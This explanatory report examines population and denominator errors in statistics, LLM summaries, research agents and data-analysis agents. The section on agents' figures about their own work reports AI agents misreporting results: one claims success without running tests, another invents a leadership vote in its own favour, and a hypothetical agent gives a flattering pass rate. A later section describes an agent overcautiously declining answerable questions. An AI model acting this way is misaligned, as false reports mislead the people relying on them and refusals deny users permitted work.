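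Finding a reversal doesn't show which figure to use. The program would give the same output for Lindley and Novick's patients as for their plants, because the counts are identical. Teng and Lin criticise earlier detectors for ignoring causes. Their method repeatedly splits the data into groups in which treated and untreated people are similar, then looks for groups in which the treatment has opposite effects. But it assumes that none of the columns used for splitting is a collider, which someone has to check first.

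The relevant variable may also be missing from the table. If Charig and colleagues had not recorded stone size, no program could have found the reversal. A language model might suggest which variables to look for. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), all the models tested named plausible unmeasured confounders when a structured prompt asked for them. An analyst would still need to collect data on those confounders to find out whether any of them mattered.

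Berkson's paradox is even harder to detect by searching. Every row in the hospital's records belongs to a hospital patient, so a program can't split the records by hospitalisation. The records don't include the 8,944 people who stayed out of hospital.

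## How the population disappears when a result is put into words

Of the people in hospital without disease A, 85% have disease B. Without the words "in hospital", that sentence would be false, because only 10% of all people without A have B. The data, code and division behind the 85% would still be correct, but a reader of the shorter sentence couldn't tell that anything was missing.

The help desk's figure can also be reported as if it covered a wider population. The data show that 80% of the tickets customers rated last quarter got a satisfactory rating.

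| Change | Sentence after the change |
|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | Last quarter, 80% of tickets got a satisfactory rating. |
| Widened group | Last quarter, 80% of the company's customers were satisfied with support. |
| Present-tense generality | Customers are satisfied with support. |

An analyst can easily correct a dropped qualifier, because the 600 unrated tickets are still in the table. A widened group is harder to correct, because it includes people the data never covered. Many of the company's customers may never have contacted support, and no query on the tickets table will show what they think.

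The present-tense version leaves out the number and the date as well as the group. Linguists call such a sentence a generic, a claim about a whole category with no "some", "most" or percentage. Strictly speaking, it can't contain a denominator error because it gives no rate. But it is harder to correct than a wrong percentage, because nobody can say how many unhappy customers would make it false.

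A careless summary can drop several limits on who and what a figure covers at once. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which includes instructions for writing finance texts that are hard to summarise, gives the example of a 12% rise in one quarter in the use of digital advisory tools among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region. A summariser might write only that digital advisory adoption rose 12%, which looks like a worldwide figure.

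### Summaries of scientific papers

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. They chose four older models in January 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, and tested six newer ones in March 2025, including ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the summaries, 4,300 covered abstracts from leading journals and 600 covered full medical articles.

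Coders marked a text's conclusion as generalised if it contained a generic claim, a result in the present tense, or a recommendation to act. A summary overgeneralised if its conclusion was generalised and the original's was not. In one abstract, for example, the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B turned this into a statement that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

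Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
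| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The paper's highest overgeneralisation rate, 73%, is the difference between Llama's 93 and the abstracts' 20, so it applies to one model with one prompt.

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an effect similar to what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this. A simpler explanation is that the instruction didn't mention scope. "The drug is effective" isn't obviously inaccurate, so a model could follow the instruction and still omit the doses and the 26 weeks.

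The paper also has a denominator problem. It describes Llama's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but the 39 is an odds ratio. Odds divide the cases that have a feature by the cases that lack it, not by all cases. The figure can't be a ratio of two shares, because 20% of the abstracts had such a conclusion and 39 times 20% is 780%. When given a plain request, Llama wrote 89 generalised conclusions where the abstracts had 20, or about four and a half times as many.

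The comparison with human writers used the 100 full medical articles, which experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries had one, that odds ratio would mean 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, on the science news site Scimex, applied the "five times" figure to all 4,900 summaries and described them all as summaries of abstracts. The comparison with experts included no summaries of abstracts and none by Claude or Llama models.

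Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the coding measures whether a summary departs from the abstract's wording, not whether the wider claim is unwarranted. Researchers often generalise further in their own discussion sections, and readers may want a summary to do some of that generalising. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are justified, but argue that when someone asks only for a summary, it should keep the original's scope.

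The coding can also flag a summary that keeps the population and pass one that drops it. One of the listed overgeneralisations is a DeepSeek summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" but still named the group, adults with obesity. "Last quarter, 80% of customers were satisfied" would pass as a restricted conclusion because it has a number, a past tense and no recommendation, though it doesn't say which customers were surveyed. The study is good evidence that these models broadened claims, but it doesn't count how often they changed the population.

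Readers seem to take generics broadly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate conclusions from psychology and medicine on a scale from applying "only to the people studied" to applying to "all people". Laypeople found the generic versions more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople's would be the highest. These are ratings of single sentences, so they don't show how either model would summarise a paper.

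### Research agents in 2026

Evidence on newer models is less direct. Grawitch ran the three prompts from the 2025 study on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same generalisations, but he used only one article. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) ran a much larger test in a different setting, using seven systems that searched for sources and wrote long reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and contrary findings. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more meant it was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

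On the largest set of questions, 29% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Luna and 27% by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more. The share was about half for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares are rough, because one of the two people who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the language model's scores of 3 or more.

Not all of these faults concern populations. One recurring pattern that Singha Roy and colleagues identify is "scope expansion", where a result from particular conditions is presented as a general one. Other patterns include joining separate findings into a stronger conclusion and using words like "definitively". The researchers don't give a separate rate for scope expansion.

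In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summaries because its models stayed closest to the original texts. On the 2026 measure, the two Claude models overstated about twice as many conclusions as the two GPT-5.6 models. The tasks and scoring differed too much to show that either company's models changed, but the 2025 advice is no longer safe to rely on.

Instructions worked better here than in the earlier study. Telling Sonnet 5 to calibrate its claims reduced the share of overstated conclusions from 61% to 44%, on a slightly smaller set of questions. Giving it the full text of its cited documents reduced the share to 51%, and doing both reduced it to 25%. Doing both reduced Luna's share from 29% to 12%. The full text would help if the agents usually work from short search excerpts, because they can't repeat a qualification they haven't seen.

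The user's question may also encourage overly broad answers. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more overstatement when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, because the agent dropped qualifications to justify a choice. Similarly, if a manager asks a help desk agent "How satisfied are customers with support?", the agent could repeat the word "customers" in its answer even if it counted only rated tickets.

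### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

People also leave out the population when they restate a result, and a well-known recent case is about AI. On 18 August 2025, *Fortune* published Estrada's *MIT report* (2025) under a headline stating that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The source was *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA initiative. According to THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025), the report found that 60% of organisations had evaluated enterprise-grade AI systems, 20% had reached the pilot stage and 5% had reached production.

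| Denominator | Share of all organisations surveyed | Share of this group that reached production |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations surveyed | 100% | 5% |
| Organisations that evaluated such a system | 60% | 8% |
| Organisations that ran a pilot | 20% | 25% |

The 95% consists of all organisations that had not reached production, most of which had never run a pilot. Of every 20 organisations that had run one, 15 had not reached production, a failure rate of 75%. Even that may be too high, because a pilot still running would count as a failure. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who examined the report, adds that success required a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a project that broke even also counted as a failure.

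The headline also widened the group from custom tools to generative AI in general, although nearly 40% of organisations said they had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. It also changed the unit from organisations to pilots. A company that ran ten pilots and put one into production counts as one success in the survey, even though nine of its pilots failed, so "75% of pilots fail" would also be wrong.

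S&P Global (2025) distinguished between companies and projects in its own survey. It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, and that the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its proof-of-concept projects. Readers can tell from this wording that the 46% is an average across organisations rather than the share of all projects scrapped.

Wiblin considers a 25% success rate impressive given how demanding the standard was, but the sample is too small to support much enthusiasm. He infers that the shares come from the report's 52 interviews. If so, about ten organisations ran pilots and two or three succeeded. With three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The right denominator, organisations that ran pilots, excludes most of the sample, so the corrected figure is much less certain than a reader would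 guess from "25%".

Wiblin points out that the report itself referred to a 95% failure rate, so journalists weren't the only ones at fault. *Forbes*, *Axios*, *The Hill* and *Harvard Business Review* then repeated the claim. An agent that searched for the failure rate of AI pilots could find 95% on many reputable sites and take their agreement as confirmation, though they all relied on the same survey.

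### Agents' figures about their own work

An agent that finishes a task usually reports how it went, and those reports contain rates too. Suppose a coding agent has 200 tests to run. Forty crash before they start, and 152 of the other 160 pass. The agent could report that "95% of tests passed", which is true of the tests that ran, but only 76% of the 200 passed. The user probably wants to know whether the software works, and the 40 tests that crashed may be the ones that would show it doesn't.

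This mistake seems likely, but direct evidence of it is thin. Most documented cases of agents misreporting their work involve plain falsehoods. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots, but it had run no tests. When users asked for the results of a vote on whether o3 should remain leader, o3 invented a result in its own favour, although 9 of the 13 votes were against it. A reader could disprove either claim by checking the test log or the ballots, but anyone who checked the log behind the coding agent's 95% would find 152 real passes.

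A July 2026 study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, doesn't fill the gap, because none of the main faults it lists is a rate calculated over the wrong cases. The researchers gave frontier agents two questions from unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The researchers blame the agents' poor judgment. The agents abandoned promising ideas on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course.

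The closest measured case is the source list at the end of a research report, which a reader may take as a count of the documents the agent read. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 cited 1,458 documents across 65 reports and opened 34 of them (2%). Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%) and otherwise worked almost entirely from search excerpts, which had a median length of 585 characters.

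## How often data agents get the population wrong

Several research groups have counted data agents' mistakes and sorted them by cause, but their categories combine denominator errors with other mistakes. The published percentages also have different denominators, so similar figures can measure very different things.

### DS-STAR's silent errors

Yan and colleagues found 405 silent errors by the agent DS-STAR and sorted them by main cause. DS-STAR delivered an answer for 970 of the 1,054 tasks, and 171 of those answers (17.6%) fell into the largest group, "wrong scope or selection".

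| Divided by | All 405 silent errors | The 171 scope or selection errors |
|---|---|---|
| 580 runs that scored zero | 69.8% | 29% |
| 970 delivered answers | 41.8% | 17.6% |
| 1,054 tasks | 38.4% | 16% |

The number of denominator errors could be lower or higher than 171. Some of the 171 are different mistakes, such as using the wrong source. But a join that drops a year of data without warning probably counts as a transformation error, and transformation errors made up another 12.4% of delivered answers. Yan and colleagues also examined only runs that scored zero. Their benchmarks give partial credit on some tasks, so an answer that used the wrong population could earn a few points and be left out of the audit.

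The overall rate depends on the mix of tasks, just as Berkeley's overall admission rates depended on where people applied. DABStep, a benchmark of questions about financial data, made up 450 of the 1,054 tasks. DS-STAR got 32.9% of them right, so DABStep accounts for about 302 of the 580 runs that scored zero. With fewer DABStep tasks, the same agent would probably have had a lower rate of silent errors.

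Yan and colleagues ran six existing agents with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DS-STAR had the lowest combined share of silent errors and missing answers, at 46.4% of tasks, and the highest share was 83.0%. The researchers were testing RADAR, their own system for catching such errors. They don't say who assigned the causes.

### Wrong filters and wrong groupings in database queries

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied four specialist Qwen-based models that turn questions into database queries. The models answered 508 questions. An automatic test ran each query on the original database and on 24 to 59 altered versions, and rejected any query whose result differed from the reference query's on even one version.

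The rejected answers made up 742 distinct cases, each a question and the query a model wrote for it. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged why each case had failed.

| Reason for the rejection | Cases | Share of 742 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's query answers the question wrongly | 288 | 39% |
| The reference query seems to be the worse answer | 213 | 29% |
| The question doesn't settle the point at issue | 184 | 25% |
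| The altered data are unrealistic | 47 | 6% |
| The two results contain the same information | 10 | 1% |

Of the 288 wrong answers, 129 had a wrong filter, 44 a wrong join, 31 a wrong aggregate and 30 a wrong grouping. Wrong filters make up 45% of the wrong answers and 17.4% of the rejected cases. The 17.4% is almost the same as DS-STAR's 17.6% only by coincidence, because it is a share of answers that had already failed a test, while DS-STAR's figure is a share of all delivered answers, including correct ones.

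Many of these questions don't ask for a rate, so a wrong filter isn't always a denominator error. One asks for a student's phone number, and another asks which car saves the most fuel. The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the cases twice and gave the same label 89.5% of the time, but it could have made the same mistakes both times.

Grouping mistakes were much more common in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, which used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The paper estimates that 60–70% of 174 wrong results came from aggregating data at the wrong level. In the census by Liu and colleagues, wrong groupings and wrong aggregates together account for 21% of the wrong answers. The SAL estimate amounts to 104–122 queries, or 21–24% of the 500 questions in the test.

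The difference may come from the questions. In the SAL test, 300 of the 500 questions were complex, and the system got 40.7% of those right and 96% of the simple ones. The 60–70% figure is also a rough estimate from inspecting outputs. The two studies don't show whether filters or groupings cause more trouble in general.

### Seventeen analyses of the same eye patients

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it compares the number of cases in each analysis with a known correct number. Between February and July 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed public data from an earlier study of treatment for an eye disease. It wrote and carried out its own analysis plan in nine runs and followed a plan written by the researchers in nine others, one of which failed completely.

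One question was how long patients took to reach a certain level of vision. The original study had 5,978 cases for this question.

| Who wrote the plan | Completed runs | Runs with 5,978 cases | Runs with another number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 2 | 7 (all with 5,794) |
| The researchers | 8 | 7 | 1 (with 5,809) |

Eight of the 17 completed analyses (47%) therefore had the wrong number of cases. Keane writes that every completed run with the researchers' plan matched the original, but the paper's table lists 5,809 cases for one of them.

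The 47% is a poor estimate of how often agents choose the wrong cases. In at least six of the seven runs with 5,794 cases, Claude made the same mistake at the boundary of the group, the kind that occurs when someone writes "more than" instead of "at least". Although the runs were separate sessions, these errors are closer to one repeated mistake than to six independent ones. For the same reason, repeating an analysis and checking that the results agree would often have missed the error.

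The error also made little difference to the result. The 184 missing cases were 3% of the total, and the median time to reach the required vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run. A wrong population matters less when the missing cases are few or resemble the rest.

Counting the wrong unit distorted the results more. In the run with 5,809 cases, the agent split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows, where the original analysis had 35,949. This raised the statistical model's concordance, the share of pairs of patients it puts in the right order, from 0.749 to 0.867, so the model looked much better at prediction than it was. Keane notes that nobody could have detected this from the output alone.

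Keane also compared the agents' written summaries with the logs of their calculations, and the numbers nearly always matched. In one run, the code defined the group of patients wrongly, but the summary accurately described the group the code had used. A reader could have found the mistake by comparing that description with the plan.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Most benchmarks grade an agent's answer against a reference answer, and the people who write reference answers also choose wrong populations. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow, two popular sets of database questions. An AI agent flagged possible faults, and human experts made the final decisions.

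These figures include ambiguous questions and formatting problems, so they overstate how often the population was wrong. But many of the faults would be familiar from agents' own mistakes:

- Some questions about schools had reference queries that also counted school districts. The column that separates the two carried the label "unuseful".
- Queries about racing drivers who finished a race left out those who finished one or more laps behind the winner.
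- Some queries joined tables in a way that duplicated rows, and then counted the duplicates.
- Four queries stopped at the first moment of the last day in a period, which left out nearly all of that day.

Jin and Zhu then took 100 BIRD questions, corrected 48 of them, and retested 16 agents. On average, 16.4 of an agent's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. For 12 questions, correcting the reference query alone made CHESS's answer right. In five of the 12, the original annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates from a count. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake on two of those five questions and received credit for it.

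Faulty reference queries can make an agent's error rate look too high or too low. Liu and colleagues measured both effects. Two SQL experts judged answers from two of the four models without seeing the reference queries or the test results.

| | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the strict test rejected | 14% | 26% |
| Accepted answers that the experts called wrong | 17.7% | 15.1% |
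| Rejected answers that the experts called wrong | 36.8% | 36.3% |

Combining the rows gives a rough error rate for each model, as judged by the experts. The rate is about 20% for XiYan-32B (0.86 × 17.7% + 0.14 × 36.8%) and about 21% for Kwai-32B by the same calculation. These rates are nearly equal, although one model had looked almost twice as error-prone as the other on the strict test.

### When the question is unclear

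In 184 of the 742 rejected cases, GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the question allowed both the model's query and the reference query. For example, a question might leave unclear whether to count duplicates once or how to handle ties. A benchmark that marks one of these readings wrong counts a reasonable choice of population or unit as an error.

An agent that makes such a choice should still tell the reader. But tests of database queries compare only the results, so a clear description earns no credit. Suppose the reference answer to the help desk question is 32%, and an agent replies that customers gave satisfactory ratings to 80% of the tickets they rated. The agent would fail the test even though it made no denominator error. If the reference answer were 80%, an agent that reported "80% of all tickets" would pass despite making that error.

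None of these studies isolates denominator errors. To do that, researchers would have to compare the rows behind each figure with the sentence that reports it. Keane's check of summaries against logs comes closest, but it covers only 17 analyses of one dataset.

### When a wrong query gives the right result

A query can count the wrong cases and still return the expected result on the test data. For example, a query that doesn't exclude trial accounts will pass if the test database has none.

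To estimate how often a wrong query can pass a test, Liu and colleagues made small changes to reference queries, such as dropping a condition. They kept 832 changed queries that gave a different result from the reference query on at least one version of the database. On the original database, the only one most tests of this kind use, 7.0% of them gave the same result as the reference query. These mistakes were artificial, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. Jin and Zhu found the same weakness in BIRD and had to alter the data for six of their 100 questions so that wrong queries would fail.

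*ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this problem silent divergence and proposes a way to measure it. The benchmark has 550 questions about artificial business databases. The full test checks whether a query that passed also gives the right result on a second database built to expose the likely mistake. It can also check whether the query's result matches that of a plausible wrong query.

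The published rates come from a much simpler check, which mainly flags queries that return the right result but differ in wording from the reference query. In June 2026, it flagged 290 of GPT-4o's 307 correct results (94%). Most questions have many correct queries, so the 94% is almost no help in telling how often GPT-4o got the right result by luck.

Mishra and colleagues have applied the full test to only four questions and found no silent divergence, but these questions were unlikely to reveal any. Each compares the sum of a column with the sum after replacing blanks with zeros. Adding zeros doesn't change a sum, so the results differ only if every value is blank. An average would have been a better test, because replacing blanks with zeros changes its denominator. For the help desk's ratings, this would lower the average from 80% to 32%.

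ESQ-Bench shows how the choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. GPT-4o answered the 227 hardest questions with and without a description of the database.

| | Queries that ran | Correct, as a share of queries that ran | Correct, as a share of all 227 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the description | 201 | 115 of 201 (57%) | 51% |
| Without the description | 117 | 91 of 117 (78%) | 40% |

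Without a description of the database, GPT-4o had to guess the names of tables and columns, and almost half of its queries failed to run. Mishra and colleagues think the queries that ran were mostly for easier questions. Someone who saw only percentages based on the queries that ran would conclude that describing the database makes the model worse.

An agent can answer correctly without using the data. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions from three benchmarks but withheld the data files. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. Nie and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some answers and guessed others from general knowledge. When a question can be answered without the data, a correct answer doesn't show that the agent counted the right rows.

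### Do newer models make fewer of these mistakes?

Stronger models seem to misread questions less often. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on questions about scientific data and recorded the first mistake in each wrong answer. Scope errors, in which a model misunderstood what it was supposed to analyse, and errors in choosing variables were less common in stronger models. Using the wrong method and misjudging how variables were related remained common. GPT-5.4, the best model on open-ended questions, answered 95% of the purely descriptive ones correctly but only 58% overall.

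The way Shi, Ren and colleagues counted errors may explain part of this pattern. They recorded only the first mistake, so a model that stops misreading questions has more chances to show a mistake in its method. They also removed questions with ambiguous interpretations, where choosing a population is often hardest. They gave the models the right dataset, whereas DS-STAR had to find its own files, which could be why scope and selection was its largest group of silent errors.

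A newer model also improved DS-STAR itself slightly. On the 104 tasks of KramaBench, one of the three benchmarks in the audit, DS-STAR scored 0.36 with GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025 version), 0.48 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.53 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Human experts scored 0.77. The audit of silent errors covers only the runs with DeepSeek, so it can't show whether the higher score with Luna came from better choices of population or from something else.

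Given a description of the database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65% of all 550 questions on ESQ-Bench correctly, and GPT-4o answered 56%. Mishra and colleagues attribute Claude's higher score to fewer queries that ran but returned wrong results. They don't report how many of those queries involved the wrong cases.

None of these error counts covers the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5. Scope errors have declined, but these models may still make them, because a model can do well on single, clear questions and still fail to carry forward earlier filters and definitions, as models did in the long sessions of LongDS-Bench.

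## Fixing the population before anything is computed

Many of these errors begin because nobody has said which cases the figure should cover. Clinical trial researchers address a similar problem by stating an estimand before they compute anything. An estimand is the exact quantity a study will estimate, including its population.

### Estimands in clinical trials and social science

The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, finished its rules on estimands in 2019. In the US edition, the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an estimand specifies the treatments, the patient population, the variable measured in each patient, and the summary that compares the groups. It also specifies how to handle intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or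 whether it exists. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) reports that pharmaceutical companies have widely adopted the framework.

A cancer patient who switches to another drug has had an intercurrent event. The trial team can use her later results anyway, count the switch as a failure, or ask how she would have done if the other drug had not been available. Each choice answers a different question, and the answers can differ even within the same trial. If the trial ends before anyone observes a patient's outcome, that patient has missing data instead, which is a problem for the analysis and not part of the question.

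According to the FDA guidance, a team should start from the clinical question, and the choice of data or method should not determine the estimand. An agent reverses this order when it runs `AVG(satisfied)` first and then decides how to describe the result.

The guide *Defining Clinical Trial Estimands* treats the analysis set as part of the method, separate from the target population. Readers often can't work out one from the other. *Eliminating ambiguous treatment effects using estimands* (2023) notes that some methods use data from all patients but estimate an effect that applies only to some of them. *Causal clarity in statistical software* points out that the inputs to a statistical function don't reveal the target population either.

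*What Is Your Estimand?* (Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, 2021) argues that every quantitative study in social science should state its target, the theoretical estimand, in terms that don't depend on a statistical model. The researcher then links it to an empirical estimand, which involves only observable data, and chooses a method last. For the help desk, the theoretical estimand could be the share of all 1,000 tickets that left the customer satisfied. The empirical estimand could be the share of satisfactory ratings among the 400 rated tickets, which equals the theoretical one only if the same share of unrated tickets left the customer satisfied.

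Many studies still leave the target vague. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) examined 90 publications that appeared to test a medical prediction model on a new population or in a new setting. Seventeen of them only discussed such a test as future work. Of the 73 that attempted one, 50 (68%) specifically described its goal. With all 90 publications in the denominator, the share is 55.6%.

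### A declaration for data agents

A shorter version of the estimand could work for everyday rates. The agent would fill in six lines before writing a query, as in this example for the question "What share of last quarter's tickets left the customer satisfied?"

| Line | Entry for the help desk |
|---|---|
| Unit | One ticket, counted once however many messages it has |
| Population | All tickets that customers opened |
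| Exclusions | None, so open tickets stay in |
| Period | Last quarter, by the date the customer opened the ticket |
| Missing cases | Keep unrated tickets in the population and report the lowest and highest possible share |
| Expected count | 1,000, according to the help desk's quarterly report |

The expected count should come from a source other than the table the agent is about to query, because any tickets missing from the table would also be missing from a count based on it. If an expected count of 1,000 is written down before the query, an average over 400 ratings will look incomplete.

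The distinction between intercurrent events and missing data helps with the third and fifth lines. A customer who ignored the survey probably still has an opinion, so their rating is missing data. But 300 of the 1,000 tickets are still open, so nobody can have an opinion yet on how they ended. The agent has to decide what the question means for those tickets.

| Treatment of the 300 open tickets | Possible satisfied share |
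|---|---|
| Leave them out of the population | 46% to 89% of 700 |
| Count them as not satisfied | 32% to 62% of 1,000 |
| Treat their ratings as missing | 32% to 92% of 1,000 |

Leaving out unclosed tickets makes sense for a manager who wants to know how well the staff resolve tickets. It would be risky when comparing two teams, because a team that never closed its hardest tickets would look better than it is. Similarly, the FDA guidance warns against comparing the patients in each group who stopped their treatment, because different kinds of patients may stop in each group.

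No study has tested such a form on data agents. The closest evidence is from Keane's eye-disease analyses, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually had the correct number of cases when it followed the researchers' plan, but not when it wrote its own. A correct written definition seems to help, but a form the agent fills in itself may help less. The agent could also declare whichever population is easiest to compute. Even then, a reader who saw "rated tickets" on the form would know what the 80% covers.

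### How a semantic layer works

If an agent fills in the form afresh each time, it may define satisfaction differently on Monday and Tuesday. A semantic layer avoids this by storing the decisions in a maintained file that defines each metric of a database, including its filters and denominator. A simplified entry might look like this:

```yaml
metric: satisfaction_rate
numerator: tickets with a satisfactory rating
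denominator: tickets with a rating
exclude: spam
date: when staff closed the ticket
```

A question then goes through these steps:

1. A manager asks how satisfied customers were last quarter.
2. The model matches "satisfied" to `satisfaction_rate` and works out the dates.
3. In one kind of semantic layer, the model requests the metric by name, and ordinary software turns the definition into SQL. If the metric doesn't exist, the software returns an error.
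4. In the other kind, the definitions are a document in the model's prompt, and the model writes the SQL itself. It can still misread or ignore them.

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested the document version in April 2026. They work at Cube, a company that sells semantic layers. They wrote 100 questions about a sample retail database with 25 tables and gave them to Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the table definitions and once with an additional document of about 9,000 characters. The models had one attempt each time and couldn't run their queries first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results against those of reference queries. One reference query was too heavy to run, which left 99 questions.

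| Model | Correct without the document | Correct with it | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 (51%) | 67 (68%) | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 (46%) | 68 (69%) | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 (45%) | 68 (69%) | 27 | 4 |

The last two columns count the questions each model got right only with the document and those it got right only without it. The gains from having the document are far too large to be chance. The differences between models are small enough to be chance, but 99 questions are too few to reveal a modest difference.

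The database records each store's daily stock of each product. Without the document, models often added up the stock for all dates, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. If a store has the same ten chairs on its shelves for 1,000 days, this method counts 10,000 chairs. The document prevented this error, among others, with an instruction to use only the latest date for each product and store.

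Other rules in the document determined which rows to count. "Sales" on its own meant online sales, which have their own table. One promotion code meant "no discount", so queries about discounts had to exclude it. The data ended in 2009, so models that measured "last quarter" from today's date got no rows.

Each model still failed 31 or 32 questions with the document. Many of these needed percentiles, correlations or other calculations that the document didn't define. Others needed complicated queries, and a few were ambiguous. Rumiantsau and Fokeev think a longer document could fix these failures, but they haven't tested this. Adding definitions for the questions the models failed would also make the benchmark a poor test of the new document.

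The result may not hold for agents that work in a loop. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention, without giving figures, an internal experiment in which an agent with tools and equivalent knowledge of the data did no better than models with only the table definitions. They also don't report how much of the improvement came from better populations rather than, say, correct formulas.

### Letting rules decide whether to answer

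A population definition helps only for questions that have one. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) presents QueryProof, an agent that uses fixed rules to decide whether to answer, ask for clarification or abstain. The underlying model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, mostly writes the SQL.

The rules check the user's question against a semantic layer and a list of what the database contains. If the question asks about a period that the data don't cover, or a concept with no matching metric or column, QueryProof abstains. If a term matches two metrics, it asks which one the user means. In Lee's semantic layer, "gross revenue" matches one metric and "revenue" matches two, so QueryProof asks only about "revenue". Lee also tried letting the model choose between the matching metrics. This avoided a few needless clarifying questions but produced four times as many wrong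 answers when the user's question was ambiguous.

Lee's benchmark has 400 tasks about two artificial company databases. In roughly half of them, the right response is to ask, abstain or refuse. Lee kept 80 tasks for a final test and compared QueryProof with a larger, 32-billion-parameter model that got none of the rules or definitions. Lee's "false success" rate, the share of returned answers that were wrong or that the system should not have given, was 0.754 for the larger model and 0.351 for QueryProof.

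The 0.754 figure includes 16 queries that failed to run, and no user would mistake a failed query for an answer. Excluding them narrows the gap somewhat.

| | QueryProof | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| False successes, as Lee counts them | 13 of 37 (35%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |
| Without queries that failed to run | 13 of 37 (35%) | 33 of 49 (67%) |
| Without failed queries, as a share of all tasks | 13 of 80 (16%) | 33 of 80 (41%) |
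| Correct answers to answerable questions | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

QueryProof never gave a wrong number for an answerable question. All 13 of its false successes were answers to questions where it should have asked for clarification or abstained. Nine of them were among the 16 questions that were unanswerable from the data, so the rules missed more than half of that group. The agent was also overcautious with the 40 answerable questions, declining 12 and asking for needless clarification on another four.

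Lee acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. One person designed the databases, the rules, the correct answers and the scoring, and real company data may be much messier. The agent's list of synonyms contained five phrases that matched all 16 ambiguous test questions and appeared nowhere in the development material. Lee removed them before the test, but their presence shows that test questions had already influenced the design. Because the larger model had no semantic layer, the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the extra information.

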